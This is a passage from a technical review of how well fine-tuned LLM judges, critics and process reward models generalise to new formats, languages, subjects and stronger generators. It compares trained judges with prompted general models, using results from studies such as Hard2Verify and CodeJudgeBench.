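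ProofVerifier's gains carried over well to independently built tests. On ProofBench, another collection of graded proofs, training raised accuracy by 8.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 12.5 points for the 32-billion-parameter model, more than on Yang and colleagues' own test. The smallest model beat Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model, by 2.3 points on Yang and colleagues' test but trailed it by 7 points on ProofBench, where only the 32-billion-parameter model came close to Gemini.

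Changing the style of the proofs reduced the benefit more. Yang and colleagues made versions of their test in the style of mathematics forums, textbooks and research articles. On these versions, ProofVerifier-8B's lead over its base model fell from 5.2 points to between 1.5 and 3.3. ProofVerifier-8B was right only 58.2% of the time on the forum-style proofs.

Fine-tuning can also produce a large gain on a different benchmark outside mathematics. *Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model to judge answers about images, using only verdict labels, raised its score on a different multilingual benchmark by 14% over simple prompting and by 10% over a prompt that also requested reasons.

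### Four judges on each other's tests

The best-known case against trained judges is *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Bu and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024). They ran four published judges, with 7 or 13 billion parameters, on one another's tests. JudgeLM, PandaLM and Auto-J were trained to compare two answers, and Auto-J was also trained to score single answers. Prometheus was trained only to score single answers from 1 to 5. None of the four was trained on MT-Bench, which covers conversations with several turns.

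The Prometheus column gives the correlation with the reference scores, and the other columns give the percentage of verdicts that match the reference. Each judge's result on its own test is in bold.

| Judge | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | **82.4** | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.40 | 48.7 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4 | **69.0** | 40.0 | 0.42 | 55.2 |
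| Auto-J-13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | **53.6** | 0.61 | 51.7 |
| Prometheus-13B | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | **0.86** | 53.2 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.74 | 66.9 |

Huang and colleagues write that trained judges can surpass GPT-4 on material like their training data, but only Prometheus clearly does so here. JudgeLM scores slightly higher than GPT-4 on F1, at 73.0 to 72.8, but lower on accuracy. GPT-4 had supplied the reference scores for the Prometheus test, so Prometheus won by predicting GPT-4's earlier scores better than a newer version of GPT-4 did.

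Outside their own tests, the judges did worst when the format changed. Prometheus agreed with the reference on only 24.6% of JudgeLM's pairs when it compared the two answers directly, but on 54.2% when it scored each answer separately and the higher score won. The format therefore accounted for about half of its gap to GPT-4 on that test. Auto-J, which was trained on both formats, generalized best, although it also had more parameters than JudgeLM and PandaLM.

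The judges also relied heavily on appearances. LLMBar contains pairs of answers in which the wrong one looks better, for instance because it is longer or more fluent. On its four adversarial sets, the trained judges chose correctly 17% to 47% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4 scored between 64% and 77%.

Other tests covered single aspects of an answer, such as whether it contained invented facts. Auto-J detected these in 58.3% of question-answering cases and Prometheus in 47.9%, compared with 72.5% for GPT-4. Replacing their usual prompt with one about factual accuracy made almost no difference, which suggests the two models were no longer following the instructions. A safety-specific prompt did help Auto-J on a safety test, raising its accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%.

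Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning turns a language model into a "task-specific classifier", a program that has learned to sort one kind of input into fixed categories. To test this, they trained three models on each judge's data. The first was a Vicuna language model that wrote out its judgement, the second used the same language model but returned only a label or score, and the third was DeBERTa, a much older type of model with about a twentieth of the parameters. On the JudgeLM test, the three scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3%. They also agreed with one another far more than with GPT-4. On the Prometheus test, their scores correlated at 0.95 to 0.98 with each other and at about 0.63 with GPT-4's.

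This is good evidence that a judge can do well on a familiar test without much general ability. But DeBERTa scored only 31.7% on the Auto-J test, compared with 47.6% for the judge that wrote out its answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that many of the Auto-J texts were too long for DeBERTa.

The study doesn't include the judges' base models, so it provides less evidence about what abilities the judges lost in training. JudgeLM's 48.7% on MT-Bench could be much lower than its base model's score, or higher. The four judges also date from 2023 and learned by imitating labels or written judgements, so the results may not apply to newer critics that learned to reason by reinforcement learning.

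### A new format

Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026) provide the missing baseline in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*. At Meta, they trained versions of one 30-billion-parameter model to judge single images, for example on whether an image is safe or matches its description. They then had the judges choose the better of two images by the same criteria. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the possible verdicts, in percent.

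| Judge | Matching the description, pairs | Safety, pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, prompted | 59.4 | 73.1 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 55.8 | 49.4 |
| After reinforcement learning | 60.6 | 82.2 |

Supervised fine-tuning made the model worse than its base on both tasks, and by almost 24 points on safety. A developer testing only in the original format would not have seen this, because the fine-tuned judge scored 89.5 when judging the safety of single images, compared with 85.2 for the judge trained by reinforcement learning.

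Wu and colleagues credit reinforcement learning, which they think rewards a judge for learning the criteria instead of memorising which labels go with which inputs. But their reinforcement-learning judge also writes out its reasoning before the verdict, while the fine-tuned one learned to give only the label. The reasoning may explain why the first judge could adapt to pairs. The gain on matching descriptions is also only about a point.

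Smaller changes to the prompt can be just as damaging. *Deploying Tiny LVLM Judges for Real-World Evaluation of Chart Models* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2025) tested LLaVA-Critic-7B, a trained critic for tasks with images, on pairs of answers about charts. The model agreed with the reference 76.8% of the time when it judged one criterion per prompt. When a single prompt covered both factual correctness and informativeness, it never gave a usable judgement and scored 0%. LLaVA-Next, a related model with no critic training, fell from 72.1% to 0.9%, so critic training wasn't necessarily the cause.

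### A new language and a new source of scores

A judge trained in one language keeps much of its skill in another. In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026) translated the 100,000 scored answers used to train Prometheus into Spanish and Basque. They trained 8-billion-parameter judges on each language separately. The table gives the average correlation with the reference scores on a similar test in each language.

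| Training language | English test | Spanish test | Basque test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompted only) | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| English | **0.84** | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Spanish | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Basque | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| All three | 0.79 | **0.79** | **0.77** |

Every trained judge beat the untrained ones in every language. Training on Basque helped with Spanish almost as much as training on Spanish did. Combining the languages gave the best results in Spanish and Basque but lowered the correlation in English by 5 points, although the combined set was three times as large.

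The results were very different when the answers and scores came from another source. For the test in the table, GPT-4o wrote each answer to match a target score from 1 to 5, much as in the training data. Zubiaga and colleagues' second test, FLASK, has human scores for qualities such as factual accuracy and helpfulness. They ran both tests on two sizes of Latxa, a version of Llama 3.1 adapted to Basque. These are the correlations in English.

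| Judge | GPT-made test, before training | GPT-made test, after | FLASK, before | FLASK, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latxa 8B | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Latxa 70B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.84 | – | 0.68 | – |

On tests similar to the training data, the trained 8-billion-parameter judge tied with GPT-5.2 and the trained 70-billion-parameter judge beat it. On FLASK, which differs from the training data, the small judge still did better than before training, but its correlation was little more than half of GPT-5.2's. The large judge did worse on FLASK than before training. The pattern was the same in Spanish and Basque.

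Even the small judge improved only partly on FLASK. It became better at ranking answers, but its scores in English and Spanish moved further from the human scores. In English, its mean squared error rose from 3.2 to 3.8, so its scores were typically off by almost two points on a five-point scale.

Zubiaga and colleagues think that small models gain because they start with too little knowledge of judging, while large models already judge well and learn bad habits. Training raised the small model's correlation on FLASK from 0.30 to 0.39 and lowered the large model's from 0.59 to 0.44, so their scores ended up close together. This could have happened because both learned much the same scoring habits from the training data, which were better than the small model's own but worse than the large model's. This explanation fits Huang and colleagues' description of trained judges as classifiers. With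 ProofVerifier, however, the larger models gained more even on outside tests, so the effect of size on transfer seems to depend on what the training teaches.

### A new subject

Moving to a new subject can wipe out the gain from training altogether. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, show this for process reward models, which score each step of a solution, usually without written reasons. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer each question 16 times and took a weighted vote. Each solution counts as much as the score of its weakest step, and the answer with the highest total wins:

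chosen answer = the a with the largest sum of min(step scores) over all solutions ending in a.

Suppose three solutions end in answer A, with lowest step scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, and two end in B, with 0.9 and 0.8. A plain majority vote picks A, but a weighted vote, which adds up the scores for each answer, picks B by 1.7 to 0.7. If the scorer can't distinguish good legal reasoning from bad, it gives both groups similar scores, and the weighted vote picks the same answer as the plain vote. The table shows the percentage of right answers with a scorer trained only on mathematics.

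| Subject | Plain vote | Weighted vote | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4 | 67.2 | 4.8 |
| Physics | 58.5 | 61.5 | 2.9 |
| Chemistry | 58.7 | 60.7 | 2.0 |
| Biology | 75.4 | 75.7 | 0.3 |
| Philosophy | 44.8 | 45.2 | 0.3 |
| History | 49.2 | 49.4 | 0.2 |

The gain shrinks as the subjects become less mathematical. It averaged 0.7 points across all subjects except mathematics. Checking a calculation in physics is much like checking one in algebra, while errors in history are often factual.

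Code seems close enough to mathematics for critique skill to carry over. *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (2025) reports that step scorers trained on mathematics improved code generation by 4% on average, about as much as scorers trained on code. Critics that write out their critiques show smaller gains. *RefCritic* (2025) tested a 14-billion-parameter critic trained on mathematics. After revision with its critiques, 54.1% of programming problems were solved correctly, compared with 52.4% when the untrained base model was the critic. On graduate-level science questions, the figures were 59.3% and 57.7%. Xi and colleagues' mathematics critic also showed small gains on university-level questions, as did Gandhi and colleagues' Python critic on other programming languages. Polezhaev and colleagues' critics had more mixed results on new tasks. CriticGPT found real problems in answers that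 weren't code, but there was no baseline to show how much its training contributed.

The steepest fall was in ChartJudge-2B, a very small judge with 2 billion parameters. Laskar and colleagues trained it on 9,725 of Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgements of chart descriptions and answers to questions about charts. On three chart tests, it chose the better answer 52% to 65% of the time, compared with 3% to 54% for its base model. Some of that gain came from learning to give verdicts in the required format, which the base model often failed to do.

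They then had both models compare descriptions of molecule images. On about 3,000 pairs, the base model agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts 80.3% of the time, and ChartJudge-2B agreed 49.5% of the time. A 7-billion-parameter version of the base model, with no judge training, reached 90.6%. On charts, training had made ChartJudge-2B more prone to favour answers for their length or position, a bias that could have brought its verdicts on molecules close to chance.

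### Why the skill is lost

A trained judge can fail on new material because it lacks the necessary knowledge or because training made it worse at judging that material. Comparing it with its base model helps to identify the cause. ChartJudge-2B's base model judged molecule descriptions well, so a lack of knowledge in the base model can't explain the trained judge's failure. The same is true of Latxa 70B on FLASK and the corpus-trained judge on the ProofVerifier test. In these cases, training either damaged an ability or taught a rule that didn't fit the new material.

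Dependence on the judging format is the best documented of these habits. Laskar and colleagues trained one version of their judge only on pairs and another only on single answers, and each lost the ability to judge in the other format. The loss of more general skills also contributes. When Huang and colleagues prompted JudgeLM and PandaLM to reason before giving a verdict, both still answered in their usual format. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered JudgeLM's accuracy on its own test from 82.4% to 68.6%. However, GPT-4 also did worse with examples on the PandaLM test, so that drop alone isn't a sign of damage from fine-tuning. A similar loss of general skills may explain why a model trained to write formal proofs nearly always picked the first of two proofs in Ulusan and colleagues' tests.

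A judge can also learn to predict a particular scorer's scores instead of learning which answers are good. Latxa 70B gave the top score more often with each round of training. Its agreement with people improved slightly on conciseness and readability but fell on logical correctness and factual accuracy, which matter most to people who want a critic to find errors.

A lack of knowledge better explains why small judges that do improve still trail large models. Zubiaga and colleagues found that a judge's knowledge of the language mattered more than training examples in it. The Basque-adapted Latxa 8B, trained to judge with English examples, reached a correlation of 0.76 on the Basque test, while an ordinary Llama model trained with Basque examples reached 0.72. Fine-tuning also isn't the only reason small judges do badly on new subjects, because small models without judge training struggle outside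 mathematics too. In Laddha and colleagues' tests, the drop in accuracy from mathematics to general questions ranged from under 10% to nearly 40%, depending on the model family.

### What has helped

Varied training data is the best-supported remedy. ProofVerifier's data combines several problem sources, proof-writing methods and generators. When Yang and colleagues restricted one of these at a time and trained for the same number of steps, the 8-billion-parameter judge's accuracy fell from 76.8% to the following levels.

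| Training data | Share of data kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer ways of producing proofs | 32% | 69.9% |
| Fewer sources of problems | 44% | 72.9% |
| Fewer generators | 39% | 74.1% |

Each restriction also removed more than half of the data, so having fewer examples may explain part of the loss. It can't explain all of it, because restricting the problem sources lowered scores more than restricting the generators, even though it left more data. These scores come from Yang and colleagues' own varied test, so they don't directly show how much variety helps on outside material.

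The most reliable way to handle new subjects is to include them in the training. Zeng and colleagues further trained a mathematics scorer on about 84,000 solutions to questions in 14 subjects. In law, the resulting model improved on plain majority voting by 7.9%, compared with 1.3% for a scorer trained only on mathematics. A larger Llama model had labelled the training data by marking the first wrong step in each solution. The scorer improved even though a manual check suggested that only about 75% of the solutions were labelled correctly. Adding deliberately inserted errors brought no significant further gain. The test covered the same 14 subjects as the training, so the result doesn't show that the scorer would do well on other subjects.

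Laskar and colleagues similarly suggest retraining ChartJudge-2B briefly for each new kind of image. They also found that averaging the parameters of a judge trained on pairs of answers and one trained on single answers restored much of the ability each had lost. The combined judge was even better at comparing pairs than the one trained on pairs. Qian and colleagues report that JudgePanel, which already led the other judges they tested, ranked higher still after being adapted to each test's subject. Unlike using a general model, retraining requires knowing in advance what the judge will assess.

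The training method may matter as well. Yang and colleagues first tried supervised fine-tuning on analyses their labelling models had written, but it made their judge's reasoning worse, probably because the judge copied those models' quirks of style, so they switched to using reinforcement learning from the start. Together with Wu and colleagues' results, this suggests that rewarding correct verdicts is safer than imitation when the material will differ from the training data. But the corpus-trained proof judge was also trained with rewards, and it still did worse than its base model on another set of proofs.

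Critique data can also be useful without training a critic on it. *CritICL* (2026) describes putting critiques of smaller models' mistakes into a larger model's prompt. With Llama-3.1-70B, this did better than ordinary worked examples on graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry, physics and quantum mechanics. The larger model's parameters don't change, so it can't lose general skills. The 2024 version of Huang and colleagues' study recommends a simpler precaution: bringing in a commercial general model when a trained judge has to work outside its training data.

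## When the answers come from newer and stronger models

Developers train a critic on errors from existing generators, then use it on answers from later ones. Newer generators make fewer errors, and the remaining errors may be of kinds that were missing from the critic's training data. The general models that compete with the critic also keep improving, so a critic that isn't retrained can lose its lead over them. Most of the evidence again concerns verdicts and step scores, not written critiques.

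### Judges trained on older answers

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges on answers from weaker, mostly older models and tested them on answers from stronger, mostly newer ones. They grouped nine open models by how often each solved olympiad-style mathematics problems from the DeepScaleR collection. The four weaker models, including Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2-7B, solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and the five stronger ones, including Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B, solved 42% to 50%.

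Each test item pairs a right and a wrong answer to the same question from the same generator, so a judge can't rely on differences in style between generators. It has to pick the right answer whichever order the two appear in, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time. The test scores only the verdict. The judges started from Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B, and learned from GPT-4o's judgements through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimization (DPO), or both at once.

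If A(x, y) is the accuracy of a judge trained on answers x and tested on answers y, the main measures are:

- future-proofing = A(old, new) − A(old, old)
- refresh advantage = A(new, new) − A(old, new)
- backward compatibility = A(new, old) − A(old, old)
- question generalisation = accuracy on unseen questions − accuracy on questions from the training data, with new answers to both

The table gives accuracy in percent on unseen DeepScaleR questions, averaged over the three base models.

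| Training method | A(old, old) | A(old, new) | A(new, old) | A(new, new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 46.5 | 43.5 | 44.2 | 44.6 |
| DPO | 54.8 | 51.4 | 54.4 | 56.6 |
| Both | 62.2 | 57.9 | 61.6 | 63.8 |

Every judge trained on older answers scored 0.9 to 6.2 points lower on newer ones, depending on the base model and method. No method consistently had the smallest drop, but judges trained with both methods remained the most accurate on average. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, the drops were only 0.1 to 1.8 points.

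Training judges on older models' answers helped almost as much on newer models' answers, adding an average of 19.4 points on the older answers and 19.3 on the newer ones. Singh and colleagues conclude that trained judges struggle with newer models' answers, but the untrained base models were also less accurate on these answers, averaging 31.6% compared with 35.1% on the older ones. The comparison may make training look slightly better than it should, because the base models started close to the 25% expected from guessing and had little accuracy to lose.

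Retraining on newer answers still raised accuracy on those answers, by 0.3 to 2.0 points with SFT, 4.3 to 7.0 with DPO and 4.0 to 7.6 with both. The retrained judges mostly did better on newer answers than on older ones, while their base models did the opposite, so the judges must have learned something from the newer answers that they couldn't learn from the older ones. They also remained useful for older answers, with backward compatibility ranging from −3.3 to +2.1 points, though it was negative for every judge trained by SFT alone.

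Continuing to train an existing judge on newer answers takes less compute than full retraining. In the scores Singh and colleagues published, it closed about half of the gap to full retraining on unseen questions for Llama-3.1-8B, a sixth for Mistral-24B and none for Ministral-8B. These scores don't support their statement that it nearly closed the gap for two of the three base models.

Accuracy fell more on unseen questions than on newer answers, by an average of 4.9 points compared with 3.6. The most accurate judge, Mistral-24B trained on newer answers with both methods, scored 81.3% on questions from its training data and 71.1% on unseen ones. The untrained models scored almost the same on both sets of questions, so the trained judges had probably memorised something about the questions they had seen.

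The study covers only a modest advance in generators. The newest date from early 2025, and none was built to reason at length before answering. The losses could be much larger with models from late 2026.

### Hard2Verify

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test that uses solutions from models that were among the best in 2025. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote step-by-step solutions to 80 problems from recent mathematical olympiads and similar competitions. The test includes 200 of these solutions, with 1,860 steps in total. Fifty-two annotators, 35 of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, marked every step as correct or incorrect.

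The work took more than 500 hours. Each solution went through an initial annotation and three rounds of review. On average, grading took 90 minutes and review took 63. The annotators counted a step as wrong if it contained an error, lacked a necessary justification or relied on an earlier wrong step. They marked 42% of the steps as wrong.

Pandit and colleagues then tested 23 general models prompted to act as critics, along with six process reward models, which only score steps. In one task, the model had to identify the first wrong step or recognise that there was none. In another, it only had to judge whether the whole solution was correct. The scores are balanced F1.

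| Model | Type | First wrong step | Whole solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | General | 69.7 | 89.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | General | 60.6 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | General | 37.3 | 70.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Process reward model | 37.3 | 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Process reward model | 32.5 | 57.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | General | 16.4 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | General | 2.5 | 28.2 |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 at finding the first wrong step on ProcessBench, an older test with problems from grade-school to olympiad level, but 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*. Its score dropped despite its specialised training and 72 billion parameters. It scored only 4.8 points higher than the version with 7 billion parameters.

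Llama-3.3-70B, a general model, fell even further, from 58.0 on ProcessBench to 2.5, so the fall doesn't show that the training had become useless. Within the Qwen2.5 generation, specialised training still made up for a tenfold difference in size. The 7-billion-parameter process reward model scored almost twice as high as Qwen2.5-72B, a general model, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored more than twice as high. But Qwen3-14B, a general model from the next generation, matched Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B with a fifth of the parameters.

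The exact scores of the process reward models are uncertain. Pandit and colleagues used 100 of the test's own solutions to choose the score below which a step counted as wrong, which should have helped these models. The published rates for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B correspond to accepting 10 of 18 correct solutions and finding the first error in 23 of 82 flawed ones, so its score of 37.3 seems to have been calculated from only half of the test's solutions.

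### Harder problems or stronger generators

ProcessBench and *Hard2Verify* differ in more than their generators. About 78.5% of the solutions in *Hard2Verify* answer open-ended questions, such as requests for a proof, compared with 10.3% in ProcessBench. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) notes that the *Hard2Verify* solutions are also much longer, and that ProcessBench's problems had been public for years. A model might have seen some of those problems and their solutions in training, which would inflate its ProcessBench score.

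What counts as an error may also differ. According to Pandit and colleagues, process reward models typically estimate whether a step could still lead to the right final answer. A proof step could lead to the right answer but still lack a justification that their annotators required.

Controlled experiments can separate the effect of problem difficulty from that of generator strength. Zhou and colleagues had 15 prompted models judge one another's answers, and found that the two factors mostly affect different kinds of mistake. On harder problems, judges rejected more correct answers but showed no clear trend in how often they rejected wrong ones. With stronger generators, they accepted far more wrong answers. On mathematical problems that every generator sometimes got wrong, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B.

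Weaker generators more often make visible errors, such as contradicting themselves. A stronger generator may miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, which leaves a judge fewer clues. *Hard2Verify* shows a similar effect. Three models wrote its solutions, and all three caught errors most easily in those by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three at solving the problems.

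The pattern Zhou and colleagues found suggests that stronger generators caused much of the critics' trouble on *Hard2Verify*. The weaker critics failed mainly by approving nearly everything. GPT-4.1, for example, accepted 98% of the correct steps and caught 14% of the wrong ones. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B accepted 89.5% and caught 22.1%, but it accepted only about half of the fully correct solutions, so the problems' difficulty or the solutions' length probably also contributed. The 41-point fall can't be divided exactly between these causes.

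Problem difficulty by itself can also limit a trained verifier. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) tested 7-billion-parameter verifiers, which judge whether an answer is right, by using them to help choose among several answers to hard geometry problems. A verifier trained only on easy and medium problems raised accuracy by 3.3 points over a majority vote. Adding hard problems to the training data increased the gain to 10.5 points.

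Larger general models also have trouble judging answers from stronger generators. Zhou and colleagues found that as the generators improved, GPT-4o lost much of its advantage over Qwen2.5-7B as a judge, because both missed most of the errors. Scale helps with answers from newer models mainly when developers keep replacing the general model with a better one.

### Trained judges against newer general models

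General models have improved quickly enough to overtake many trained judges. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 5,352 pairs of responses to programming tasks, all written by recent models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4. A program had checked which response in each pair was correct. Skywork-Critic-70B and Self-Taught-70B, two trained judges from 2024, scored about 56%, where guessing would give 50%. Qwen3-8B, a small general model that reasons at length, scored 65.6% without judge training, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82.1%.

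The judges' training data is another possible explanation besides their age, because most of it concerned general preferences between answers and little of it involved code. Comparing models with a common starting point is more informative. Judge training lowered the score of one 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from 64.7% to 63.1%, and the score of a related 32-billion-parameter model from 67.7% to 62.6%. Training the 14-billion-parameter model further on solving mathematics and coding problems raised its score to 73.9%. Training on solving problems was therefore better preparation for judging code than judge training that included little code.

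Results from 2026 are less one-sided. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 judges could predict which of two pieces of AI-written code a developer had preferred. The table gives accuracy in percent for code completion, edits to existing code and answers in a chat. The scores are low partly because many judges changed their verdict when the two answers were shown in the opposite order.

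| Judge | Type | Completion | Edits | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | General | 55.6 | 38.8 | 52.4 |
| GPT-5 | General | 54.2 | 40.8 | 51.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | General | 51.4 | 41.6 | 57.6 |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | Trained judge | 48.6 | 32.0 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | General | 46.4 | 31.8 | 27.8 |
| Selene-1-70B | Trained judge | 46.0 | 30.4 | 24.4 |

Skywork-Critic-70B, fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-70B, still beat the general version of that model by a wide margin in chat and very slightly on the other tasks. It tied with GPT-5 in chat but trailed it by 5.6 points on completion and 8.8 on edits.

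The trained judges did poorly in large part because their verdicts often changed when the order of the two answers was swapped. On pairs where a judge's verdict stayed the same, Selene-1-70B was right 67.4% of the time in chat, more often than any general model, and Skywork-Critic-70B did best on edits. These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because each judge was consistent on a different set of pairs. The test also measures agreement with developers' preferences, which depends only partly on finding errors.

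Trained judges also did worse on average than a prompted Qwen2.5-7B in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), which tested them on unfamiliar custom criteria, such as whether an answer could harm a brand. Some of these judges were safety filters designed for a much narrower use.

General models have improved partly because many of them can now use more computation for each verdict. When Pandit and colleagues raised gpt-oss-120B's reasoning effort from low to high, its balanced F1 for judging individual steps rose from 61.5 to 74.6. A process reward model that returns only scores can't benefit this way. Taking a majority vote over several short judgements from the smaller gpt-oss-20B barely helped, so the benefit seems to require longer reasoning about each step.

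Developers also replace general models more often than specialised ones. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (June 2026) still treats Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, released in early 2025, as the state of the art among models of its kind. Old comparisons can therefore mislead in both directions. The Open Proof Corpus judge tied with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that is little evidence of how it would compare with the general models of late 2026. Nor can we infer much from an old judge's defeat about what new training could achieve.

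### Training a newer base model

Supporters of critique training can reply that a fair comparison would give the latest version of the general model the same training. Lan and colleagues' critiques also worked as training data for a newer base model.

Singh and colleagues' scores allow a rough comparison between changing the base model and updating the data. They trained Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B on the same older answers and tested both on newer ones.

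| Judge, tested on newer answers | DPO | SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B, trained on older answers | 54.9% | 53.3% |
| Ministral-8B, trained on newer answers | 59.2% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-24B, trained on older answers | 65.4% | 65.2% |
| Mistral-24B, trained on newer answers | 69.7% | 71.1% |

Changing the base model while keeping the old data added 10.5 to 12 points, and updating the data for the smaller model added 4.3 to 7.6. Doing both worked best. But Mistral-24B is three times the size of Ministral-8B and only about three months newer, so most of its advantage probably came from size. A newer base model of the same size isn't always a better judge. Between the two 8-billion-parameter models, the newer Ministral did much better than Llama-3.1 with DPO, equally well with SFT and slightly worse with the two combined.

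The geometry experiments also support training the larger model. On hard problems, accuracy was 47.3% with an untrained 32-billion-parameter verifier and 53.4% with a trained 7-billion-parameter one. Training the 32-billion-parameter verifier raised accuracy to between 57% and 58%.

Recent base models can still gain a lot from judge training, as Qian and colleagues found with JudgePanel and Kong and colleagues found with their proof judge. But training a strong reasoning model on poorly matched judge data can make it worse, as the losses on *CodeJudgeBench* show.

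Labelling new training data can take a lot of time. At *Hard2Verify*'s rate of about two and a half hours per solution, relabelling a set as large as the Open Proof Corpus judge's training data would take more than 4,000 hours. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes how to train a model to find the first wrong step without human step labels. The trained model scored 8.5 to 13.3 points higher than the same base model prompted as a judge on the four parts of ProcessBench. If the method also works on solutions from the newest generators, developers could train a new critic from each new base model with little human labour.

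Prompted models need maintenance too. *PromptOps* (2026) describes "judge drift", in which an unchanged judge model agrees less with people as the conversations it evaluates change. In the paper's experiments, repeatedly revising the prompt restored much of the lost performance. Revising the prompt still requires some new human judgements to check against, but it is usually much less work than retraining a model.
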